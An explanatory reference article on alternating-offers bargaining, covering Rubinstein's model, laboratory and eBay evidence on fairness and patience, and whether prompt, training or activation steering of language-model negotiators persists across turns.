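# Alternating-offers bargaining between language-model agents, and whether steering lasts across turns

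## What are alternating offers, language-model negotiators and steering?

In alternating-offers bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something of value until one accepts the other's latest proposal or time runs out. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known mathematical model of it in 1982, which predicts the split that fully rational players would reach. The model applies to negotiations such as company mergers, partnership break-ups and legal settlements. Researchers now also run such negotiations between large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A language model that negotiates like this, usually on somebody's behalf, is called an agent. Trials have also begun outside the laboratory. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic opened a classified-ads marketplace to its San Francisco staff for a week, partly to learn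 how close we are to markets in which AI agents represent both buyer and seller.

Steering means deliberately pushing a model toward a trait or goal, such as generosity, patience or anger. Much of the evidence on steering in bargaining comes from games with a single decision. In a longer negotiation, each decision depends on what both sides have already said and offered.

### A negotiation over $100

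Suppose that agents A and B have three rounds to divide $100, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. A first proposes $70 for A and $30 for B. B rejects this and proposes $40 for A and $60 for B. A rejects that and proposes $55 for A and $45 for B. This is the last round, so B would get nothing by refusing, and B accepts.

A round here means one offer and the reply to it, and a turn means one message by one agent. B's first message both refused the offer in round one and made a new offer to start round two, so the three rounds took four turns. If the rules had allowed only one round, this would have been an ultimatum game, in which B can only accept the $30 or leave both sides with nothing.

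The $100 is the surplus, the total gain that the two can share if they agree. In a sale, the surplus is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If the buyer would pay up to $300 and the seller would accept $200 or more, a deal at any price in that range creates $100 of gain. At $255, the seller gets $55 and the buyer $45, the same division that A and B reached.

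### How a language model negotiates

A language model continues a text. To make it negotiate, researchers write a system prompt, instructions at the start of the conversation that give the model its role, its payoffs and the rules. On each of the agent's turns, software sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, and the model generates the next message. In a simple set-up, the model has no other memory of the negotiation, so B's demand for $60 can affect A's next offer only because the demand is in the text sent to A's model.

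Software then has to find the offer in the reply, which is difficult because a buyer who mentions $200 might be making a binding bid, posing a hypothetical or remarking on what similar goods cost. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that a program can execute. One command registers a price, another accepts or rejects an offer, and a third sends free text to the other party. The agents also write out private reasoning that the other party never sees. Because every price is on record, the program can calculate each side's share of the surplus without anyone interpreting the prose.

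*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of economic games for language models, uses a simpler format for the same purpose. Each proposal has a field for each side's amount and a separate field for a message. In one transcript, two agents, Alice and Bob, have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Each round of delay reduces the value of Bob's money by 10% but doesn't affect Alice's. A discount factor (δ) is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when agreement comes a round later, so Bob's is 0.9 and Alice's is 1. Alice asks for $900. Bob rejects this and proposes an even split, which Alice accepts immediately, even though Alice would lose nothing by waiting. After one round of delay, Bob's $500 is worth $450.

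### Three ways to steer

The simplest way to steer a model is to instruct it in the prompt, for example to be generous or to hold out for a better price. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) compared its own method with a prompt that asked a buyer agent to get the lowest possible price and to stay polite throughout. The first part of that instruction is about offers and the second is about wording, and a model could easily follow one better than the other. Instructions also have no numerical strength. *Very generous* is more than *generous*, but by an unknown amount. *DIAL* (2026) proposes a numerical control for how closely a model follows an instruction, on the grounds that prompting does not reliably provide such control.

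Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so its effect is present on every turn without further action. Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models from the Qwen3 family to bargain. The models learned first from examples of negotiations between models, and then by trial and error against a fixed opponent, with a reward that depended on how the negotiation went.

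Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the activation. Activation steering adds another list of the same length while the model generates its reply:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is a number the experimenter picks, and h' is the altered activation that the rest of the model uses.

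The vector v is computed from pairs of contrasting examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made two copies of each multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer showing the desired behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activation at that letter in both copies, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The two copies are otherwise identical, so most of the activation unrelated to the behaviour cancels out.

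For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands. If activations average (3, 1) for generous answers and (1, 2) for selfish ones, then v is the difference, (2, −1). Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, −0.5), so an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5), which is closer to the generous average.

The sign of α sets whether steering is toward the trait or away from it, and its size sets the strength. At α = 0 the model is unsteered. Large values in either direction damage the text. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model with values from −5 to 5 and found that at the extremes its stated reasons stopped matching its choices and its answers occasionally switched between English and Chinese. They kept most of their analysis between −3 and 3. Those limits do not apply to other experiments, because the same α steers more strongly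 when v is longer or is added at more places in the model.

The source of the contrasting examples also matters. Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping co-workers. The model answered under five different instructions to be altruistic and five to look after itself. The resulting direction separates two kinds of written answer, and only an experiment can show whether it also controls the number an agent proposes in round three of a negotiation.

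*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that activation steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, but the effects of steering and prompting can add together. Panickssery and colleagues tested both on myopia about rewards, roughly a preference for a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, which is close to impatience in bargaining theory. On 50 test questions, a Llama 2 model gave the myopic answer an average probability of 0.49 with no steering, 0.66 with the steering vector alone, 0.81 with an instruction alone and 0.94 with both.

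### Steering once, or on every turn

One-time steering acts only at the start or on one turn, while sustained steering acts on every turn. Chebrolu and colleagues compared the two in price negotiations where the buyer, the agent they could steer, spoke twice. They steered it on neither turn, on the first only, on the second only, or on both. The first-only condition tests whether the effect lasts after steering stops. The vector is no longer applied on the buyer's second turn, so any remaining difference from the unsteered buyer must have come from the buyer's own earlier words and the seller's reaction to them.

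*Sustained* here refers to turns, not tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every token of a reply, but doing so for only one reply would still be one-time steering. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an even briefer intervention, which changes the stored representation of the prompt once, before the model generates anything. Later tokens draw on this representation, so the effect spreads through the reply without the change being repeated.

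An instruction fits the scheme less neatly. If an experimenter states it only once, at the top of the conversation, it counts as one-time steering. But it remains in the text that the model processes on every later turn, whereas a vector is gone once the experimenter switches it off.

An effect persists if the steered agent still differs from an unsteered one at later turns. It decays if the difference shrinks, and compounds if the difference grows. The comparison has to be with an unsteered agent at the same point in the negotiation, because negotiators change their offers anyway. Take a longer version of the $100 game in which A proposes in rounds one, three and five. The figures are invented:

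| What A offers B | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | $40 | $45 | $50 |
| Steered, effect stays the same | $55 | $60 | $65 |
| Steered, effect decays | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| Steered, effect compounds | $45 | $55 | $70 |

For the agent that offers $55 every time, the effect of steering shrinks from $15 to $5 by round five, even though its offers are the steadiest. An unsteered A would have conceded most of the original $15 difference by then.

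The values a model expresses can drift over a conversation even without steering. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked these values over ten-turn conversations by applying a simple classifier to the model's activations. It reports both the average over all turns and the net drift, which is the last turn's score minus the first's. With neither side steered, Qwen3-14B drifted by almost one standardised unit toward concern for others and away from power. Without that baseline, a reader could easily have mistaken the drift for a steering effect that compounds across turns.

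### Warm words, ordinary offers

In the transcript from *GLEE*, Alice demands $900 out of $1,000, and the message with her offer begins "Let's start fair." Nobody had steered Alice. The number and the message are separate parts of the output, and they can be inconsistent.

Steering can widen that gap between what an agent writes and what it offers. Suppose a researcher steers A toward generosity in the $100 game. In round one, A offers B $55 and writes that it wants B to come away happy. By round five, A still writes this way but offers only $50, which is what it would have offered without steering. Someone who read only the messages would conclude that the steering had lasted, even though it no longer affected A's offers.

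There are plausible but unestablished reasons to expect this. By round five, A has to choose its number in light of B's last demand, the rounds that remain, and the payoffs in the system prompt. These are the same for a steered and an unsteered agent, and may pull both toward the same figure. The rules put almost no constraint on tone. A's earlier warm messages also remain in the conversation, and models tend to continue the style of the text they are given.

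Something similar happens within a single decision. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, an agent that has caused another to lose $100 decides how much to pay in compensation. As they raised α from 0 to 5, the altruism rating that another model gave to the answers tripled, while the payment rose by only 50%. The text begins to become incoherent at the top of that range, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. In bargaining over several issues, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Anyone who claims that steering works in negotiation therefore needs to specify whether they mean the wording, the offers or the agreements.

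Most tests of activation steering in games, including all of Sun and Zhang's, stop after one decision. If steering raises A's offer from $40 to $55 in an ultimatum game, B gets $15 more, as long as B would have accepted either offer. In a five-round game, B can turn down the $55 and ask for more. A may then return to an ordinary offer, or both may treat $55 as the starting point, in which case one generous opening could affect the rest of the negotiation. Liscio and colleagues found that steering which looked successful early in a conversation often faded or reversed after a few turns, but their conversations involved no money and no offers to accept. This leaves open whether an effect measured on one decision predicts the result of a negotiation of several turns.

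## How does alternating-offers bargaining differ from a one-shot ultimatum game?

Refusing an offer ends an ultimatum game, but in alternating-offers bargaining it only causes a delay. If $100 loses 10% of its value each round and both players are selfish and perfectly rational, the player who makes the first offer gets anywhere from $10 to the full amount, depending on the number of rounds. Real people respond much less to the number of rounds. They tend to offer a little under half whether the game is short or long, and they reject offers they find too low even when doing so costs them money.

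### Working back from the last offer

Suppose A and B care only about their own money, and each knows that the other reasons the same way. In an ultimatum game over $100, A can demand everything except one cent. B prefers a cent to nothing and accepts. Ignoring the cent, A gets $100.

B could threaten to refuse anything below $50, but once a lower offer had arrived, refusing it would cost B money, so A has no reason to believe the threat. Economists call such a threat non-credible. Subgame perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for games like this, rules it out by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

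Extra rounds alone do not help B. If there are three rounds and the money keeps its full value, A can refuse everything until round three and then demand the whole $100. The earlier rounds matter only if delay reduces the money's value, so we assume it falls by 10% for both sides with each round of delay (δ = 0.9).

With two rounds, B makes the last offer. If the game gets that far, B keeps $100, which is worth $90 in round one. This $90 is B's continuation value, the amount B can expect after refusing A's offer. A therefore has to offer B $90 and keeps only $10.

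With three rounds, A makes the last offer and would keep $100. In round two, waiting for that $100 is worth $90 to A, so B would offer A $90 and keep $10. That $10 is worth $9 to B in round one, so A offers B $9 and keeps $91.

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Let xₙ be the opener's share when n rounds remain. The opener has to leave the other side δ times what that side would get by opening a game one round shorter:

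xₙ = 1 − δxₙ₋₁, with x₁ = 1

which gives

xₙ = (1 − (−δ)ⁿ) / (1 + δ)

| Rounds | Who makes the last offer | Opener's share of $100 (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opener | $100.00 |
| 2 | Other side | $10.00 |
| 3 | Opener | $91.00 |
| 4 | Other side | $18.10 |
| 5 | Opener | $83.71 |
| 10 | Other side | $34.28 |
| 11 | Opener | $69.15 |
| No limit | Nobody | $52.63 |

The last offer is an ultimatum, so whoever makes it can take everything, and both players have to allow for that in every earlier offer. The opener's share rises and falls as rounds are added, because each extra round changes who makes the last offer. An odd number of rounds favours the opener, as Crawford points out in the lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* (2013), but this advantage shrinks as the deadline moves further away.

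If the two sides differ in patience, with δ₁ for A and δ₂ for B, then A's share as opener follows from the game two rounds shorter:

xₙ = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂xₙ₋₂, with x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1

In a two-round game, A's equilibrium share is 1 − δ₂. A's own patience doesn't affect this share, because A never gets to make a second offer. Experimenters later made use of this.

### Bargaining without a deadline

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, let the bargaining continue until somebody accepts. There is no last round to work back from, but the situation is the same every time A is about to propose. Let x be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and y the share that B keeps when B proposes. Each proposer leaves the other side just enough to make accepting as good as refusing:

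1 − x = δ₂y (B is indifferent)

1 − y = δ₁x (A is indifferent)

The second condition gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting that into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, and so

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both sides are equally patient, this simplifies to 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, A gets about $52.60 and B about $47.40.

The two conditions give an equilibrium, and for equally patient players it is the only one. Let M and m be the highest and lowest shares that an opener could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium. B can secure at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. B will accept anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

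In this equilibrium, A immediately offers B exactly what waiting would be worth to B, and B accepts. The players never make counter-offers, but the split depends entirely on what those counter-offers would have been. Because delay would shrink the total, A can keep what the two of them save by not waiting. That saving is A's entire advantage from making the first offer, and it disappears as δ approaches 1.

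When each round of delay reduces the money's value only slightly, relative patience matters far more than who makes the first offer. Suppose a round of delay reduces that value by 1% for A and 2% for B. A gets 67% of the money by making the first offer and 66% if B makes it. If the reductions are only 0.1% and 0.2%, A still gets about two-thirds.

A deadline can reverse this. In the *GLEE* game, where only Bob loses by waiting, the formula would give Alice everything if there were no deadline. With ten rounds, though, Bob makes the last offer, and backward induction (reasoning back from the end) gives Alice only $410 of the $1,000.

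Rubinstein also considered delay that costs a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If the opener's cost is lower, even by a cent, the opener gets everything. If it is higher, the opener gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost per round.

### When patience is private

All of this assumes each side knows how patient the other is. Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985) drops that assumption for one player, who doesn't know which of two types the opponent is. The predicted outcome then depends on what that player initially believes about the opponent.

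A two-round game over $100 shows why private information can cause delay. Suppose B's discount factor is either 0.9 or 0.5, and only B knows which. Both types would accept $90, which leaves A with $10. Only the impatient type would accept $50, which leaves A with $50. If B refuses, B takes everything in round two and A gets nothing. A therefore expects more from the lower offer whenever the chance that B is impatient exceeds one in five. A patient B will refuse that offer, and some of the surplus will be lost to delay.

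Economists call A's tactic screening, because the offer separates the two types. In a longer game, B's reply can also be a signal. An impatient B has a reason to refuse an acceptable offer to look patient, and a patient B may have to hold out for longer than would be worthwhile for an impatient one. Delay that would be pointless with full information can therefore be rational for both sides.

### How people play

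Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published an early ultimatum experiment in 1982. Their 21 proposers had 4 or 10 German marks to divide. According to Falk's lecture notes *Bargaining experiments*, the average offer was 37% and the most common was an even split. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Across 875 observations from this experiment and several later ones, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50%, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

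Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1985) thought this was no reason to give up on game theory. They ran a two-round game over 100 pence with δ = 0.25, for which the theory predicts an opening offer of about 25 pence. In the first game, the most common opening offer was 50 pence, and responders refused 15% of offers. When the responders then played as openers, their most common offer was 25 pence.

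The design gives reason to doubt this apparent learning. The instructions told participants, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Falk also points out that a lopsided split is fairer over two games when players take turns opening, and that a 25% offer is less extreme than the near-zero offer predicted in an ultimatum game.

Güth and Reinhard Tietz (1988) chose more extreme discount factors to test this. The opener should offer 10% at δ = 0.1 and 90% at δ = 0.9, as in the two-round example above. The average offers were 24% and 30%. When participants swapped roles and played again with new opponents, the averages rose to 33% and 41%. Experience had moved offers away from the prediction at δ = 0.1 and toward it at δ = 0.9, where they were still nearly 50 points short.

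*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* (Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, 1986) varied the number of rounds. Its two-round results agreed with those of Binmore and colleagues, but in longer games openers consistently offered what the whole pie would be worth in round two. With a $100 pie and δ = 0.5, that amount is $50. The theory predicts an offer of $50 in a two-round game but only $25 in a three-round game, while an opener following this pattern would offer $50 in both.

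Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, varied the number of rounds and each side's discount factor separately. Participants divided $30 in ten games with different opponents, always in the same role, and were paid for one game chosen at random. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in the supplement to *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, reported replicating three of these games with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played each version 250 times.

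| Rounds | δ of opener, responder | Predicted offer | Ochs and Roth, first game | Ochs and Roth, tenth game | Heggedal and McKay, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 46.3% | 49.9% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 16% | 46.8% | 43.9% | 43.4% |

In a two-round game, a more patient responder should have received 20 points more. In the replication the difference was 3 points, and whether that is statistically significant depends on the test. Adding a third round, in which the opener makes the last offer, should have cut the opening offer by 24 points, but it made almost no difference.

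One of Ochs and Roth's other games did seem to support the theory. With both discount factors at 0.4, offers converged on the predicted 40%. But raising only the opener's discount factor to 0.6, which in theory should have no effect in a two-round game, brought offers back to around half. The first result may therefore have matched the theory by coincidence.

The refusals are even harder to reconcile with selfish players. Suppose that a responder with δ = 0.4 turns down $40 out of $100 and then asks for $60. Coming a round late, that $60 is worth $24, so the responder would have done better by accepting. Economists call this a disadvantageous counter-offer. Falk lists how common they were:

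| Experiment | Observations | First offers refused | Refusals that asked for less than the refused offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and colleagues (1985) | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin and colleagues (1988) | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth (1989) | 760 | 16% | 81% |

In Heggedal and McKay's replication, 31 of the 32 counter-offers in the three-round game were disadvantageous. In the two-round games, 23 of 30 were disadvantageous with the less patient responder and 28 of 57 with the more patient one. The share fell partly because a responder who loses less by waiting can more easily ask for something better than the refused offer.

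### Fairness or limited foresight?

Güth and colleagues concluded that people will not use a strategic advantage if the result seems socially unacceptable. Binmore and colleagues replied that people try an even split first in an unfamiliar game, but abandon it once they understand which player has the advantage. Zwick and Mak review the dispute in *Gaming with Fairness* and conclude that neither side won.

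Neelin and colleagues' results suggest limited foresight. The first movers in their experiment made offers that followed the size of the round-two pie, which a simple preference for equal shares cannot explain, but they ignored what would happen after round two. Each further round requires another layer of reasoning. To open a three-round game correctly, A must work out what B would offer in round two, which depends on what B expects A to do in round three.

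Limited foresight cannot be the whole explanation, because people also depart from the theory when they need to look only one round ahead. A responder considering a disadvantageous counter-offer knows both amounts and can compare them with one multiplication. Some may not do the calculation, but the behaviour persisted in experiments where people played ten times, and Ochs and Roth concluded that their participants cared about something besides money.

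People who offer nearly half in an ordinary ultimatum game seem to do so largely because they expect a low offer to be refused, and probably not out of generosity. Falk describes an experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick in which a responder who refused got nothing but the proposer still kept the proposed share, so refusing hurt only the responder. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the selfish offer that the theory predicts. Zwick and Mak attribute the motive to responders, who dislike being treated unfairly, rather than to proposers wanting to be fair.

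Whether people exploit an advantage also depends on where it comes from. Zwick and Mak compare two sets of experiments on bargaining without a fixed deadline. In one, the players' money lost value at different rates. The opener should get 91% when the discount factors are 0.9 for the opener and 0.5 for the other side, and 18% when they are reversed. Openers actually did better in the second case than in the first. Equal final cash payoffs fitted the results well, and these require a larger share for the side whose money shrinks faster.

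In the other set, each round of delay cost each player a fixed amount, such as 0.1 shekels for one and 2.5 for the other, out of a pie of 30. The theory predicts that nearly everything goes to the player with the lower cost. After some experience, people played much as predicted. Perhaps it was easier to see which player lost less by waiting, or perhaps the weaker side found this kind of advantage more legitimate.

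Eythan Weg and Zwick then let either side quit the fixed-cost game, which left both with nothing except the costs they had already run up. For selfish players, quitting is an empty threat. People quit in only 4 of 108 games, but having the option changed the outcomes. The figures below are for a $20 pie and players opening for the third time with the lower cost of delay ($0.10 per round against $2.00).

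| | No option to quit | Option to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand exceeded by a quarter of openers | $18 | $14 |
| Games in which the opener got at least 80% | 59% | 0% |

This experiment isolates the distinctive feature of an ultimatum game better than changing the number of rounds does. Proposers demand much more when the responder can only delay a deal than when an offended responder can prevent one.

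No single explanation covers all these results. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Fairness best explains refusals, and limited foresight best explains opening offers in games of three or more rounds.

### Bargaining on eBay

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied people spending their own money, whereas laboratory players divide money that an experimenter has given them, usually under rules they have just learned. The study covers 88 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where a buyer can pay the listed price or propose a lower one. Buyers made an offer on more than 25 million of these listings. The seller could then accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, and the buyer could respond to a counter-offer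 in the same way. Each side could make up to three offers and had 48 hours to answer each offer from the other.

The final price tended to favour the side with more bargaining power, as the theory predicts. Patient buyers paid less, with patience measured by the shipping speed they chose after the purchase. This evidence is indirect, because buyers who choose slow shipping may simply be more careful with money. Experienced buyers also paid less, and experienced sellers got more. For used goods, the buyer's identity explained more of the variation in outcomes than either the seller or the product did. This suggests that people carry fairly stable bargaining habits from one negotiation to the next.

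Fairness also affected bargaining on eBay. If a seller lists an item at $100 and a buyer offers $60, a counter-offer of $80 splits the difference. Backus and colleagues found that people often made such offers. These were more likely to be accepted than other offers, including some that would have given the recipient more money, which a selfish player would always prefer.

The 2020 version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that only a third of eBay negotiations ended in immediate agreement, the outcome the simple model predicts when both sides are fully informed. The rest ended in a delayed agreement or none. Private information is a likely reason, since the seller does not know the most the buyer would pay, and the buyer does not know the least the seller would take. The limit on the number of offers probably played a small part, because only about 1% of negotiations reached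 it.

Messages sent with an offer can also affect whether bargaining succeeds. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimated the effect by comparing the two groups. Among people who sent messages because of the change, messaging reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14%. People took up the feature immediately, but the benefit came later, apparently as repeat users learned what to write.

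### What a refusal does in a longer game

Suppose B refuses $30 out of $100. In an ultimatum game, this costs B $30 and A $70. A may learn that B is proud or angry, but the game is over, so A can't use this knowledge. In a longer game with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, B can make up the loss by getting $33.34 one round later. B also makes the next offer, and A has to compare it with the value of waiting longer. Even a selfish B can therefore credibly threaten to refuse, as long as B can expect to do better in the next round.

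A can also learn from the refusal and use that in later bargaining. B may be patient, may care about fairness, or may only be pretending. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, tested bargaining with responders who might care about fairness and could wait. Their longer game had no deadline, and the same side made every offer. When waiting loses the players little, the theory predicts almost immediate agreement on equal payoffs, since a proposer gains little by holding out against someone who may never accept less. The participants' behaviour strongly supported this prediction.

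In alternating-offers bargaining, an agent's patience, its guesses about the other side and its response to a refusal can all change the result. Steering an agent to be more patient would give it no strategic advantage in an ultimatum game, because there is no later round to wait for.

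## Which steered traits should change the result of a longer negotiation?

Even if steering works perfectly, so that the agent has the intended trait on every turn and the counterpart knows it, some traits that change the result of an ultimatum game may have no effect in a longer negotiation, while others may have a large effect only in the longer one.

The three cases below are this reference's own calculations for the $100 game with δ = 0.9. In that game, selfish players with no deadline agree immediately, and the opener, A, gets $52.60 while the responder, B, gets $47.40.

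### Case 1: a responder who refuses less than $30

Steering B to refuse any offer below $30 gains it $30 in an ultimatum game, where A would otherwise offer nothing. Without a deadline, the same steering gains B nothing, because B could already get $47.40 by being willing to wait, and A would never have offered as little as $30.

This assumes that steering has given B a fixed rule. It might instead have given B a dislike of coming off worse, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model with this utility function:

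U = own payoff − e × (how far behind one is) − g × (how far ahead one is)

The weight e stands for envy and g for guilt. If B has e = 0.75, an offer of $30 leaves B $40 behind A and is worth 30 − 0.75 × 40 = 0 to B, the same as refusing. This B therefore has the same $30 threshold in an ultimatum game as the B with the rule.

In the longer game the two differ. Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, solved the version with no deadline for players like these, and their formula gives the envious B $49.70. Envy makes any share below half less satisfying to B, so A has to offer more to compensate. The $2.30 gain is far smaller than the $30 gain in the ultimatum game.

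### Case 2: a more patient responder

Now steer B to be more patient, so that B acts as if δ₂ were 0.95 instead of 0.9. This changes nothing in an ultimatum game. Without a deadline, Rubinstein's formula gives A

(1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.145 = 0.345

A's share falls from $52.60 to $34.50. B gains about $18 without making a counter-offer, entirely because A knows that B would wait.

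### Case 3: an opener who cares about the other side

Finally, A could be steered to put some weight, a, on B's payoff. If A's share is x, its utility is then x + a(1 − x), so at a = 0.2 a dollar for B is worth 20 cents to A. This utility equals a + (1 − a)x, which rises with x as long as a is below 1, so A still demands everything in an ultimatum game.

Without a deadline, let y be the share B keeps when B proposes. Each proposer again leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and refusing:

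1 − x = δy (B is indifferent)

(1 − y) + ay = δ[x + a(1 − x)] (A is indifferent)

Substituting y = (1 − x)/δ into the second condition and collecting terms gives

(1 − a)(1 − δ²)x = (1 − δ) − a(1 − δ²)

and so

x = [1 − δa/(1 − a)] / (1 + δ)

At a = 0.2, A keeps $40.80 instead of $52.60. Caring about B weakens A's threat to refuse. A minds a low offer less, because the rest goes to B, and minds delay more, because it shrinks B's money too. B can therefore ask for $65.80 when it is B's turn to propose, and A has to allow for that when opening. (The formula holds up to a = 0.47. Above that, A would accept nothing at all from B, and A's opening share stays at $10.)

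Oddly, A's utility is 40.8 + 0.2 × 59.2 = 52.6, the same as if A were selfish. The utility A gains from caring about B's share exactly offsets the money A loses to B.

*Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* finds effects in the same direction in a richer model, where a player's attitude depends on how the other side seems to be treating them. A player's share falls as their own altruism increases and rises as the counterpart's altruism increases.

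### Two kinds of generosity

An experimenter who steers toward "generosity" might produce guilt about being ahead instead of concern for the other side. If A has guilt of g = 0.1, giving B a dollar reduces A's lead by two dollars, which is worth 20 cents to A, the same as for an altruist with a = 0.2. In an ultimatum game against a selfish B, the guilty proposer and the altruistic one both demand everything. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the proposer offers half only when g exceeds 0.5.

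Without a deadline, Kohler and Schlag's formula gives the guilty A $51.40 and the altruistic A $40.80. Guilt disappears once A has less than B, so it does little to make A accept a low counter-offer. The altruistic A cares about B's money whatever the split.

If both agents are steered, as two copies of one steered model would be, guilt can even raise the opener's share. With g = 0.25 on both sides and no envy, the share rises from $52.60 to $53.40. Guilt reduces the value to B of getting more than half in the next round, so refusing is worth less to B, and A can demand more. Above g = 0.5, the players split the money equally.

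Relative patience can also reverse the effect. *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information* (Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2013) models bargaining between a selfish player and one who dislikes any inequality, with very short gaps between offers. Making the inequality-averse player care more about equality helps the selfish player only if the selfish player is the less patient one. A more patient selfish player would otherwise get more than half, and loses some of that share. Steering an agent toward fairness with the same vector at the same strength could therefore help or hurt its counterpart, depending on which agent is more patient.

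### How a constant trait can look like a fading one

Deadlines also make persistence harder to measure. The table gives A's equilibrium offer to B in each case, using the fixed-rule version of case 1.

| | No deadline | 5 rounds left | 3 rounds left | 1 round left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steered | $47.37 | $16.29 | $9.00 | $0 |
| B refuses less than $30 | $47.37 | $35.97 | $33.30 | $30.00 |
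| B is more patient | $65.52 | $17.62 | $9.50 | $0 |
| A cares about B | $59.21 | $20.36 | $11.25 | $0 |

The last three columns describe three separate games, of five rounds, three rounds and one. They also describe a single five-round game in which B mistakenly refuses A's first two offers. A would make these same three offers in rounds one, three and five, because A's best offer depends only on what can still happen.

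Read in that second way, the bottom row looks like decay. The A who cares about B offers $4.07 more than a selfish A in round one, $2.25 more in round three and nothing extra in round five, even though a is 0.2 throughout. Steering B to refuse any offer below $30 appears to compound, because its effect on A's offer grows from $19.68 to $24.30 and then to $30, although B's rule never changes.

A steered trait's effect can therefore disappear when a one-shot game is made longer, appear only in the longer game, or change size from round to round, even if the trait has not weakened. We can call it strategic masking when the trait is intact but the situation gives it nothing to change. Decay in the agent means the trait has weakened, so the agent would behave differently than before even in a situation where the trait matters.

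Creating such a situation would separate them. If A's final offer is $20, a selfish B accepts it and a B that still has the $30 rule refuses. The same offer in a game without a deadline would not distinguish them, since both would refuse. The test for an A that cares about B should use B's offer in round four instead of the final offer, because a selfish A holds out for $90, while the steered A accepts $87.50.

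Fehr and Schmidt make a similar point about people, whose dislike of inequality matters in some games and not in others. In an experiment they discuss, by Alvin Roth and colleagues (1991), nine people made competing offers to one responder. After five or six periods, the responder was taking everything in all four countries studied. A proposer who disliked this could not prevent it, because if they offered less, another proposer would get the deal. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this result however strongly the proposers dislike inequality.

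### How well do these models describe people?

The calculations assume that players reason back perfectly from the end, which people do not do. This assumption matters especially in Case 1, where steering B raises the ultimatum offer by $30 only because a selfish A would otherwise offer nothing. Human proposers usually offer $40 to $50, so a B who refuses less than $30 would rarely refuse an offer, and the large effect of steering would disappear even in a one-round game.

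Case 2 is also doubtful as a prediction of how people bargain. In laboratory experiments, players whose money shrank more slowly did not get the larger share that the theory predicts, although patient buyers on eBay did pay less.

Bargaining models explain people's behavior better when they include fairness. Bolton (1991), in *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, proposed that people bargain over both their cash and how it compares with the other side's, which fitted patterns in alternating-offers experiments that the standard theory could not explain. De Bruyn and Bolton (2008), in *Estimating the Influence of Fairness on Bargaining Behavior*, then tested a model of this kind on results it had not been fitted to, taken from six earlier studies covering 20 versions of the game. The model accounted for 95% of the variation in average first offers and more than half of the variation in refusals.

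That is strong evidence that a fairness preference measured in one bargaining game can help predict behaviour in another, but weaker evidence for the equilibria in the three cases. This is because De Bruyn and Bolton's model also allows for random choice and learning from experience, and because an average offer is easier to predict than one person's behaviour.

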